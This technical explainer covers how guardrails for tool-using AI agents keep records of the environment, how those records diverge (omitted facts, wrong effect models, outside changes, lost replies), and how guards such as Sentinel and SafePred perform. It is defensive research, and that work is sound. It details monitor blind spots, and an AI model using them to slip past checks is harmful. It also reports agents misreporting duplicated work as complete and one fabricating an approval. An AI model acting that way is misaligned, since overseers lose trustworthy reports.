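# When an agent guardrail's picture of the world is wrong: divergence between the guard's record and the actual environment

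## What a guardrail keeps track of and how its record goes wrong

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing tool calls. These are structured requests to other software to read or change something, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. A guardrail, or guard, is a separate component that sits between the agent and its tools, intercepts each proposed call, and allows, blocks or holds it.

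The guard needs facts about the environment where a call will take effect to decide on that call. It usually gets them from a record, such as a counter, a copy of a database or a log of earlier calls. If the record is incomplete, mistaken or out of date, the guard can make bad decisions even with a good policy. The practical problem is knowing when the guard can rely on its record to predict, when it should check the environment again, and when it should stop.

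A guard can enforce some rules without a record. For example, it can reject a call with a missing field by inspecting the call. But many rules that businesses care about depend on facts that aren't in the call. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies of three agent benchmarks, which cover customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope, mostly through simple validation of calls. One of their examples is verifying that a user owns a ticket before cancelling it. This takes a single comparison, but the guard still has to get the owner's name from somewhere. It also needs a source for facts such as whether an order has shipped or a passenger has already flown.

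Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an agent that reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then emails a combined summary to an outside partner. Each read is harmless, but the email breaks the policy because of the second read. A guard that inspects only the email call would miss that read.

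### The reference monitor

Agent guards descend from the "reference monitor", which Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of the kinds of access that the user has. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it run every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. None of these requirements concerns whether the list is right. That omission seems reasonable for file permissions, which change when an administrator changes them, but less so for a refund total, which changes with every refund.

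Later theory made the monitor's view of events explicit. *Enforceable Security Policies*, by Schneider, characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running system. In Basin's (2012) summary of the result, the sequence of system actions is enough to determine compliance with these policies. A spending cap is such a policy if the monitor observes every payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may not transfer more than a cap *c* to any one recipient in a day. The guard keeps a counter, *spent*, for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer *v* only if *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*.

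Recent work on guards makes the missing assumption explicit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guard whose guarantee rests on two conditions. "Complete mediation" means every relevant action passes through the guard before it takes effect, which is close to Anderson's second requirement. "Faithful observation" means the facts supplied to the policy match what happened.

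### The loop, in symbols

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard's work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The paper uses one symbol for the state, but two are more useful here: *s* for the authoritative state, the actual condition of the environment, and *b* for the guard's record of it. When the agent proposes an action *a*, the cycle runs as follows.

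1. **Predict.** The guard computes *b′* = Δ(*b*, *a*). Δ is the effect model, the rule for working out what an action will change.
2. **Check.** The guard applies the policy Π to *b′*. If Π(*b′*) = block, the call never runs and the record stays at *b*.
3. **Act.** Otherwise the tool runs and the environment moves from *s* to *s′*. Where it lands depends on *a*, and also on whatever other people and programs do in the meantime.
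4. **Update.** The guard sets its new record from *b′* and whatever the tool returns.

In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' version, the last step is to keep *b′*, so the guard's prediction becomes its record. Other designs check more. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes ToolGate, which gives each tool a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that determines whether the result may change the trusted record. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of the backend before each decision and combines it with a history of earlier calls, so it has less to predict but depends more on the snapshot.

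For example, a shop lets its support agent refund at most 100 units per customer per month. The refund total in the shop's payment ledger, *s*, and the guard's counter, *b*, are both 60. The agent proposes a refund of 30, and the guard predicts a total of 90 and allows it. The ledger moves to 90, the tool reports success, and the guard raises its counter to 90. The agent then proposes another refund of 20, which the guard blocks because it predicts a total of 110. Both decisions are right because the counter matched the ledger each time.

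When the guard's record and the authoritative state disagree, two errors are possible. In a false admission, the guard allows an action that breaks the policy in the authoritative state. For example, the counter predicts a total of 100 or less, but the ledger ends above 100. In a false block, the guard stops an action that would have been acceptable. A discrepancy can go unnoticed for some time before it causes either error. If the ledger had stood at 65 while the counter read 60, the refund of 30 would still have been acceptable, bringing the ledger to 95 and the counter to 90. The guard would then allow a further refund of 8 because the predicted total is 98, but the ledger would reach 103.

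### Four sources of divergence

In each of the following cases, the counter reads 60 and the agent requests 30. The guard predicts a total of 90 and allows the call, but the ledger ends above the cap.

**The record can omit a fact.** The cap also covers store credit, but the guard's record has no field for it. The customer received 25 units of store credit last week, so the true total is 85, and the refund takes it to 115. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, traces such gaps to the guard's placement, because the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible.

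The effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule uses it. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a logic language in which any fact the guard cannot derive counts as false. Palumbo and colleagues have a rule that denies an external email if it carries sensitive data and depends on untrusted input. If the "sensitive" label is missing, the email goes out. Another of their rules denies a protected call unless there is an approval, so a missing approval record blocks a legitimate call. Sankar and colleagues treat missing or malformed data as an error, which results in denial. This handles an empty field, but not a field that nobody thought to include.

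**A wrong effect model.** The refund tool also returns the shipping charge, here 15 units, but Δ adds only the amount in the call, so the guard predicts 90 while the ledger reaches 105. If the guard then commits its prediction, the error grows by the shipping charge with every refund. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider a related problem, redaction tools that sometimes fail. An effect model that marks every redacted file as clean will be wrong whenever the tool fails. For some tools, nobody can write a useful effect model. When Sankar and colleagues ran their guard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 13% of the calls it stopped were stopped because they used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands.

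**A change by someone else.** The ledger total is 60 when the guard last checks it. A clerk then refunds 25 by telephone, so the agent's refund of 30 takes the total from 85 to 115. The check-to-use gap is the time between the observation behind an approval and the moment the action takes effect, and more careful reading does not remove it. Before each verdict, FORGE waits until its policy engine has processed every logged event on which the action may depend, but the log does not include changes made by a clerk working outside the monitored system.

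**An unknown outcome.** The agent's refund of 30 succeeds and raises the ledger from 60 to 90, but the reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. The guard has no confirmation, so it leaves its counter at 60. When the agent tries again, the guard predicts a total of 90, but the second refund brings the ledger to 120.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains why reading the ledger before allowing the retry may not establish whether the retry is safe. If the read shows no trace of the refund, the request may have failed for good, it may still be in progress, or it may have gone through without being visible yet. A retry brings the total to 90 in the first case and to 120 in the other two. The paper counts a retry as justified only if the first attempt has demonstrably ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat does nothing. Services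 usually give that guarantee through an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with both attempts so that the service carries out only one.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate writes, using six simulated services and nine models. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, six frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked for the write before retrying. When the request was still in flight, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Li also tested a guard that checked for the effect before allowing a repeat. Across four models, it cut duplicates after a lost reply from 9% to zero, but for requests still in flight the rate was 68% with the guard and 61% without it. Li proves that any policy that relies on observation alone, and always finishes the job within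 some fixed time when the first request never ran, must produce a duplicate when the first request arrives late enough.

The same four causes can also make the guard too strict:

| Source | What happened | Guard's prediction | True result if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never recorded | A manager raised this customer's cap to 150 | 60 + 50 = 110, over 100 | 110, under 150 |
| Wrong effect model | Δ adds 15 for shipping, but this order shipped free | 60 + 30 + 15 = 105 | 90 |
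| Change by someone else | A clerk reversed an earlier refund of 40 | 60 + 50 = 110 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| Unknown outcome | The guard counted a timed-out refund of 30 that never ran | 90 + 30 = 120 | 60 + 30 = 90 |

For a spending cap, a counter that is too low produces false admissions, and one that is too high produces false blocks. Designers can choose which error to risk. Sankar and colleagues add an admitted call to the history before the tool runs, so that the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. In the refund example, counting the 30 units in advance would keep the total from reaching 120, but it would also allow the outcome in the last row of the table.

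Ray shows that, for a fixed body of information, each tolerated rate of missed violations has an exact minimum rate of false blocks, whatever rule the guardrail uses. This result assumes that blocking does not alter what the agent proposes next. More information can lower the minimum, which is the formal case for checking the environment again.

### The agent's own beliefs

The agent also has its own picture of the environment, separate from the guard's record. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that the agent never observes the true state directly. It has the conversation so far, including what users wrote and what tools returned.

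The agent's picture of the environment can be wrong while the guard's record is right. In an example from Wu and Gong, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder includes a headcount plan that the personnel department has put there temporarily and that only personnel staff and managers may see. The agent has no way to see this, but a guard with access to the document's restrictions could block the call. Agents also fail to notice when the environment changes. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during the task, reports that a dominant failure was continuing with the old plan and repeating much the same calls without first checking the environment.

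The agent can also be right when the guard is wrong. An agent that has just read the ledger after the clerk's reversal has the correct total, 20, and its request for 50 is proper. But the guard's record still shows 60, so the guard blocks the request. The agent and the guard can also both be wrong. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect, so an agent's report of success is poor evidence for updating a counter. A guard that copied its record from the agent's account would repeat the agent's mistakes and lose much of its value as a check.

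### Why a guard may not look

Reading the authoritative state before every decision would remove many of these errors, but sometimes that state can't be read. One of the platforms in Li's sandbox, for example, has no way to list existing posts. Surprisingly, frontier models did better there. When a write had taken effect despite an error or a timeout, they duplicated it in 13% of episodes, compared with 28% where they could read an up-to-date source and 31% where the source lagged. They mostly asked a human operator when they had no way to check, whereas when they could check, they trusted reads that could not show a request still in flight.

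Checking the actual environment can also take too long. FORGE's check against its own record took a median of less than one millisecond on a customer-service benchmark. The waits in Li's experiments were much longer. When delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before reading the environment gave exactly-once results in 99% of episodes. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave exactly-once results in 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes instead of three.

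Another reason is security. A web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions, which can mislead a guard that reads them just as they can mislead the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that guards a coding agent. By design, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool outputs. Anthropic accepts that this limits what the guard can check. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up.

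The full system blocked 0.4% of benign calls in a sample of 10,000 and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, so the 17% does not measure how many errors the missing tool outputs caused. Adding the tool outputs and the agent's own prose back to the guard's input made performance on that small test set worse.

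A guard that doesn't accept text in tool outputs as evidence can still rely on other sources. Sankar and colleagues' guard, for example, queries the backend through its own trusted adapter. A guard can do this for a shop with an orders database, but it is less clear what trusted source it could query for an agent that runs arbitrary shell commands.

### What a guard can do instead of trusting its record

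Re-reading means fetching the relevant facts from the authoritative source just before deciding. It would reveal the clerk's refund of 25 if the refund came before the read. Re-reading shortens the gap between the check and the action but doesn't eliminate it, so some services offer conditional writes, which fail if the data has changed since the read.

Reconciliation compares the record with the environment and corrects whichever is wrong. If the ledger shows 90 after a timeout and the counter shows 60, the counter should change to 90. A refund that appears twice in the ledger has to be corrected in the ledger itself, but by then the duplicate has already happened. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even when the agent later refunds it.

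A guard can also keep a belief, which is a set of possible states or a probability for each one. After the timeout, the belief would include both 60 and 90 as possible totals. A request for 10 would bring the total to 70 or 100, so the guard can allow it without checking which total is correct. A request for 30 would bring it to 90 or 120, so the guard has to delay it. If the guard keeps probabilities, it updates them with each new observation, much as a robot updates an estimate of its position.

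Approvals can expire. If permission for the refund lapses after thirty seconds, a total of 60 from this morning cannot justify a payment this afternoon. However, a clerk could still change the ledger within those thirty seconds.

As a last resort, the guardrail can hold the action, ask a person, or hand over to a safe controller. Anthropic describes an auto mode that stops the agent and brings in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and ends the process if no user is present. Stopping keeps the total under 100, but a customer who was owed the 30 units may not receive them.

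## A guard with a graph of the organisation: Sentinel

The shop's guard in the refund example needed only one number, but a guard over a company's email and documents needs many facts, such as which employees have left, which files are confidential and which outside contracts have ended. Wu and Gong, at the software company Atlassian, built such a guard, called Sentinel, and measured how much worse it performed as they took facts away from it.

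### Violations the agent cannot see

Wu and Gong study "policy-invisible violations". A tool call is one if the user explicitly asked for it, it makes sense in the conversation, nothing the tools returned contains any policy information, and it breaks a rule that depends on the missing information. Nobody is attacking the system. Examples include the onboarding folder with the hidden headcount plan, writing to an outside lawyer whose engagement has expired, and deleting an email thread that matters to a live court case.

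The PhantomPolicy benchmark has 60 violation cases in eight categories and 60 safe cases, all set in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. No file has "confidential" in its name, and contact searches return no status field. Three contacts are called John Chen: a former outside lawyer, a current outside lawyer and an internal legal operations manager. The safe cases use the same kinds of action with an acceptable recipient or document, so a guard that blocks everything scores badly.

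Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran all 120 cases without a guard. Reviewers then read the 600 traces and labelled what each agent had done, which changed 32 of the original labels. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases (90% to 98%) and in two to eight of the safe ones. These rates are weak evidence of how careful the models are, because the system prompt included instructions to be proactive and skip unnecessary questions, and no model can apply a restriction it has no way to see.

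Putting the company's general rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122, though the agent still couldn't see which file or person each rule applied to. The violation rate was 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. Agents also break rules they can read. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that places workplace rules where the agent can find them, one model submitted a regulatory return without the chief financial officer's signature, after recording an approval that nobody had given.

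### How Sentinel checks a call

Sentinel's record consists of a graph of the organisation and a list of the documents that the agent has read in the current session. The graph's nodes are contacts, documents, projects and groups, and its links are relationships such as membership. Each node has properties that the agent can't see. A contact has a status, active or inactive, and a scope. A document has a scope, a sensitivity level and sometimes an audience, such as "personnel staff only". The scopes, in order, are External, Team, Internal and Restricted.

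Sentinel always allows the agent to read a document, but adds that document to the list. When the agent proposes a call that sends, shares or deletes something, Sentinel goes through five phases.

1. Translate: Sentinel turns the call into proposed changes to the graph. An email adds a "data flows to" link from every document on the session list to the recipient. Sharing files adds a link for each file, and deleting a thread removes its node.
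2. Fork: it creates a temporary overlay on the graph, so that the original stays as it was.
3. Mutate: it applies the proposed changes to the overlay.
4. Check: it tests the result against seven rules, which Wu and Gong call invariants.
5. Decide: the most severe result wins. A block outranks a request to clarify, which outranks permission.

In the notation of the previous section, the first three phases compute Δ and the last two apply Π. The work grows with the number of proposed changes and doesn't depend on the size of the graph. A check took less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 nodes.

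| Invariant | What it requires | If violated |
|---|---|---|
| Active recipient | Every recipient is active | Block |
| Context boundary | The recipient's scope is at least that of the conversation where the session began | Block |
| Information flow | The document's audience label permits the recipient or, by default, the recipient's scope is at least the document's | Block |
| Content fingerprint | Amounts and percentages that match a confidential document follow that document's restrictions | Block |
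| Recipient context | No project member shares the recipient's name, which could mean the agent picked the wrong person | Clarify |
| Scope boundary | The recipient's scope is at least the project's, except in external sessions | Clarify |
| Liveness | The call does not delete anything of high importance | Clarify |

Sentinel's simple effect model can be wrong. The published algorithm adds a document to the session list when the agent proposes to read it, so a failed read still counts. The algorithm also has no step that writes an allowed action back to the graph, so after an allowed deletion, the thread would stay in the graph until some other process removed it.

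Each invariant can hold, be violated, or be unknown because the graph lacks the information to tell. Under Wu and Gong's definitions, an unknown result leads to a request to clarify, so the action should stop until a person answers. This fallback is sensible, but the prototype may not fully implement it. The paper's conclusion lists asking about missing entities, "rather than defaulting to Allow", among the problems still to solve.

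In *SecureGARD*, Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a later guard that gives each type of action a list of facts that must hold first. If one of them isn't in the guard's record of verified facts, the result is "waiting", and the agent may make a bounded attempt to establish it. The guard checks those extra steps too. When a tool can look up the fact, this seems better than asking the user, who often doesn't know which files are sensitive either. However, under SecureGARD's update rule, only the agent's own actions remove a fact, so a recorded approval stays in the record even if a colleague later withdraws it. No attack succeeded in Xiong and colleagues' tests, but they used attacks hidden in tool outputs, so the results can't be compared directly with Sentinel's.

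### The partner email, step by step

The session that ends in an email to an outside partner shows how the two parts of Sentinel's record work together.

The agent first reads the partner brief, which has External scope and an audience label that permits partners. It then reads the quarterly report, which has Internal scope and is confidential. Sentinel allows each read, and the session list now holds both documents.

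Next, the agent proposes to email a combined summary to Tom, a contact at the partner company whose scope is External. Sentinel translates the call into two links, one from the brief to Tom and one from the report to Tom, adds them to the overlay, and checks each against the information-flow invariant. The brief passes because of its audience label. The report has no such label, so Sentinel compares scopes. The report's scope, Internal, ranks above External, so the link violates the invariant, and Sentinel blocks the email with a message that names the report.

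Sentinel treats everything the agent has read as flowing into everything the agent sends, without determining whether the summary contains anything from the report. This catches a paraphrase that a keyword filter would miss. But if the agent had read the report earlier in the session, Sentinel would also block an email telling Tom that Thursday's meeting has moved.

Security researchers have long called this problem "label creep". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of tracking in which each document has a set of permitted readers, and a text based on several documents may go only to people who are permitted to read all of them. If staff and the partner may read the brief but only staff may read the report, then only staff may read a summary of both. As the agent reads more documents, the set of people who may see its output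 can shrink but never grow.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents without running a language model. They spread tasks of 20 tool calls over five agents and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after exposure to it. With four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over direct communication. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few of the agents lowered it. No arrangement eliminated label creep, and they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

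Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, can reduce the damage by storing a tool's result in a variable that the main model doesn't see, so that fetching a document doesn't restrict what the agent may do next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents another approach, NeuroTaint, which examines whether content from a source influenced the outgoing action. On a benchmark built for that paper, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.522 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint audits actions after the event, and it missed about one flow in fifteen. A guard that blocked only the flows it detected would have to accept similar misses.

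PhantomPolicy hardly tests how often Sentinel's approach blocks legitimate actions. Every case starts with an empty session list, whereas an office agent might read fifty files in a morning and then write to a supplier. Wu and Gong acknowledge that longer sessions would need a fuller record of where each piece of information came from.

### What Sentinel caught and missed

Wu and Gong ran the completed traces through Sentinel and through a simple content filter that looks for sums of money, low percentages and words such as "salary" or "breach". The filter serves as a baseline and is much weaker than a commercial product. Sentinel agreed with the human reviewers on 93.0% of traces and the filter on 68.8%. Each wrongly stopped five safe traces, so the difference comes from missed violations. Sentinel missed 37 of 304, and the filter missed 182.

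In ten of its 37 misses, Sentinel asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong did not count as stopping a violation. These misses are partly a result of the scoring, since in a live system the call would have waited for an answer. The liveness invariant can only trigger a request for clarification, so any deletion that it alone catches counts as a miss.

The other misses are more worrying, especially the 13 from safe cases, where the agent broke the policy in a way the benchmark's designers had not planned. The five models committed 286 violations in the risky cases, which were designed to produce them, and 18 in the safe ones. Sentinel missed 8% of the violations in the risky cases and 72% of those in the safe cases. Eighteen violations is a small sample, but it is the closest thing in the paper to a test on unforeseen situations, and it suggests that 93% accuracy is optimistic for a company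 whose problems don't match the eight categories.

Separate evidence supports Wu and Gong's view of how much the surrounding facts matter. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs business workflows that end in the same action, but one workflow in each pair breaks the policy because of something earlier, such as a missing approval. A language model that saw only the final action detected 9% of 100 violations. It detected 96% when it was given the history, the relevant records and instructions to reconstruct the state of the workflow. Seeing the history was not enough by itself, since a guard that applied rules to the history without reconstructing the state left 92% of these violations in place.

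Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no single action reveals the violation, so a large gap is unsurprising. Their four-week audit of a working marketing agent is better evidence of how common the problem is. In that audit, reconstructing the state raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points.

### How recall depends on the record

Wu and Gong prove a result that they call conditional soundness. Sentinel makes no errors of either kind if two premises hold:

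- the record has full coverage, meaning that it contains every fact needed to detect each violation;
- the invariants correctly express the policy, including its edge cases.

This is nearly true by definition, but it separates two reasons for failure. Sentinel had every relevant fact in the benchmark, so Wu and Gong attribute its 42 errors to the second premise. One recurring false positive occurs when a user asks for only some of the files in a folder.

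They define coverage as follows. Let *V* be a set of violations, *F*(*v*) the facts needed to detect violation *v*, and Facts(*W*) the facts in the guard's record *W*. Then

Coverage(*W*, *V*) = |{*v* ∈ *V* : *F*(*v*) ⊆ Facts(*W*)}| / |*V*|

If the record has all the facts needed to detect 80 out of 100 violations, coverage is 0.8. Wu and Gong argue that recall, the share of violations that the guard catches, can't exceed coverage, however good the invariants are.

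That is true of a guard that needs positive evidence before it blocks. A guard that held every email to an unknown recipient would stop violations it lacked the facts to recognise, but it would also block many legitimate emails. Coverage therefore limits what a guard can recognise, and its default for unknown facts determines how it handles the actions it can't assess.

The first premise also seems too weak for the theorem. Coverage counts only the facts needed to detect violations. Suppose the graph contains all of those facts but also lists a current lawyer as inactive. Coverage is still 1, but Sentinel blocks a legitimate email to the lawyer. Ruling out false positives would require a record with no false entries, which is much harder to achieve.

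To see what happens when coverage is incomplete, Wu and Gong deleted randomly chosen entities from the graph, with 50 trials at each level.

| Entities left in the graph | Mean recall | Lowest trial | Highest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| 80% | 79.6% | 56.7% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 68.9% | 45.0% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 62.4% | 35.0% | 80.0% |
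| 50% | 51.6% | 28.3% | 78.3% |
| 40% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

There were no false positives at any level. Recall stays at 20% with an empty graph because some checks need only the session's own data, such as where the conversation began. In the table's lower rows, recall is higher than the percentage of entities left. This is consistent with the bound, which is calculated from violations rather than entities.

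Results varied widely around these averages, depending on which entities were missing. With a tenth of the entities removed, Sentinel still caught everything in one trial but only 65% in another. Removing the most-connected outside contact lowered the share caught by 23.3 percentage points, while 8 of the 26 entities that Wu and Gong class as critical made no difference when removed one at a time. A company building such a graph should therefore start with the people it writes to most.

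Recall also depends on which labels are missing. It fell to 40% when Wu and Gong blanked every scope label, because five of the eight categories depend on scope. It was 90% when they blanked the audience labels.

Recall starts at 100% here, although Sentinel missed 37 violations in the main test, because the two tests appear to use different cases. All the lowest and highest figures in the table are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that this test used the 60 violation cases as Wu and Gong designed them. The main test used the traces that five models produced, including violations nobody had planned. So the table shows how missing facts affect a guard whose rules already fit the cases, whereas a real guard would have both missing facts and rules that don't fit every case.

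### Facts that are old or wrong

Deleting a fact is only one way to damage a record, and perhaps the mildest. Sentinel mostly blocks when it finds something wrong, and deleting a contact tends to remove reasons to block, so it is unsurprising that this test produced no false positives.

An outdated fact can give the guard a reason to block a legitimate action. For example, the graph might still list an outside lawyer as inactive after the company has renewed her engagement. Wu and Gong did not test stale or false facts, so their results can't be used to estimate how many legitimate actions an outdated graph would block.

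Their comparison of live and later checking has a similar limit. They checked 2,975 tool calls both after the run and in a simulation of live use, and every decision matched. But nobody else was changing the company's data during a run, and a deterministic program with the same graph and session history always gives the same answer. In a working company, someone could change a document's audience between the check and the email, and the comparison doesn't cover this check-to-use gap. It also doesn't cover what the agent would have done after a block, such as trying another route to the same goal.

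How serious this is depends on how hard it is to keep the graph correct, and Wu and Gong give two different accounts of that. In their discussion of limitations, they treat building the graph as an engineering challenge, because the data already exists in company systems and standard interfaces can synchronise it. In their analysis of coverage, they write that "the hard problem is *knowledge acquisition*", which includes keeping the facts up to date.

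The first view fits some facts reasonably well. For example, a staff directory already records who has left, and software can copy that record, though copies vary in quality. Atlassian, where Wu and Gong work, runs the Teamwork Graph, which collects data from a customer's other software through programs called connectors. According to Atlassian's *Evaluate third-party connectors in the Teamwork Graph*, its own connectors carry over deletions and regularly check permissions. Connectors from outside developers may only add new items, without updating or deleting old ones, and Atlassian does not verify what the developers declare about them. Permission data can also be out of date. Microsoft warns that permission changes can take up to 24 hours to reach its Copilot assistant, although the Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) now lists more frequent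 updates as launched.

Synchronisation cannot correct a fact that is missing or wrong at the source. The headcount plan in the onboarding folder is safe only if somebody in the personnel department recorded who may see it. People often don't do this, even where rules require it. Staff of the US Department of Defense (DoD) must put a block on sensitive unclassified documents stating the type of information and any limits on who may receive it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) cites an audit in which 48% of 300 documents had no such block. The sample was not statistical, and the department's own reviews of many more documents found the block missing from 9% in 2023 and 11% in 2024.

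The inspectors also found labels that were probably too strict. Of 40 types of document from one originator, only 12 had the block. All 12 restricted circulation, and eight limited it to federal employees or to federal employees and contractors. The inspectors partly attributed this to confusing guidance, which may have led staff to choose a restriction by default.

A guard that copied these labels perfectly would still release some sensitive documents and withhold some that people were entitled to see. Wu and Gong's second view, that acquiring the facts is the hard part, therefore looks closer to the truth. A guard could attach a probability to each label, but Sentinel's graph stores every label as a fact.

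## Guards that predict the effects of an action with a learned model

Sentinel's effect model is handwritten code, but nobody can write such code for every shell command or every click in an unfamiliar program. Several guards from 2026 therefore use a learned model to predict what an action will change.

Designers also want these guards to catch harm that appears only several steps later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of the programming language Python to get a project running. The project works, but other services that needed the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a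 confidential file.

A guard that tracks what is in the folder can wait and block the public link, and it needs to predict only the effect of the link itself. The Python upgrade, however, does its damage at once. The guard has no later chance to prevent it, so it has to predict the damage or ask a person before the upgrade runs.

### SafePred: consequences written in words

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the agent clicks or types, a language model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, a list of safety policies and up to seven recent steps. The model predicts how the screen will change in the short term and how the action will affect the task in the long term, such as whether it will create an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies that these outcomes would violate and explains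 why.

A fixed rule converts the list of violated policies into a risk score *r*, and the action may run if *r* is no higher than a threshold τ. Otherwise, SafePred returns the explanation to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. One language model therefore serves as the effect model and does most of the policy check, and the guard's record is whatever that model's prompt contains.

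The long-term prediction doesn't simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues rejected multi-step simulation because predicted screens drift from real ones, and because the page can change or an attacker's text can appear at any step.

SafePred was tested on an agent that ran on GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks hidden in web pages, it raised compliance (the share of tasks without a policy violation) from 54.8% to 97.6% and task completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, which also covers harmful mistakes by the agent itself, it raised compliance from 87% to 99% and completion from 22% to 35%. HarmonyGuard, a guard that judges only the current state, reached about 93% compliance on both benchmarks, with completion of 76.2% on WASP and 24% on OS-Harm.

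There is much less evidence on delayed harm, the problem SafePred was built to address. The paper's percentages imply that OS-Harm had 100 tasks, 56 with short-term risks and 44 with long-term ones. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but 35% of 44 is not a whole number, and 35% is also its rate over all 100 tasks. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from all completed tasks leaves 11 long-term ones, or 25%, compared with 10 without a guard. With a general safety instruction in its prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one.

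### How prediction errors accumulate

The longer a simulation runs, the less likely it is that every step is right. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, as the usual illustration assumes, then ten steps are all right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and twenty with probability about 36%. But a guard only needs to be right about details that could affect its decision, such as who will receive an email, and can safely be wrong about others, such as the colour of a button.

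Independence fails when each prediction becomes the input to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a standard estimate for this case. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the environment multiplies any existing error by at most *L*. After *H* steps, the error can reach

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹) = ε(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1),

which for *L* above 1 grows roughly like ε*L*ᴴ/(*L* − 1). With ε = 1 and ten steps, the limit is about 26 if *L* = 1.2, but only 4.5 if *L* = 0.8, because the environment then shrinks old errors. The forgotten shipping charge in the refund example corresponds to *L* = 1, where errors simply add up and the limit is 10.

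Language models are also more likely to make errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully solve this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped on a task that didn't depend on older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these findings, reports that the effect disappears when models use a "thinking" mode to reason before answering.

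A short context is risky for a guard because older facts may matter. SafePred's limit is seven steps, so if an agent read a confidential report and proposed to email a summary ten steps later, the report would no longer be in the guard's recent history.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline that the evidence does not confirm. Failures cluster, so runs tend to go either well or very badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes the difference. The 60% figure is therefore only an illustration, and a designer can't use it to determine how many steps a particular guard may safely simulate.

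The way a model makes its predictions can affect whether an error persists. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting what happens in text-based environments. One model predicted one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. The other received the whole sequence of actions at once and wrote a short list of changes for each action, which ordinary code then applied to the starting description. When Wang and colleagues planted a false fact, the step-by-step model kept carrying it forward, while its effect faded in the other model.

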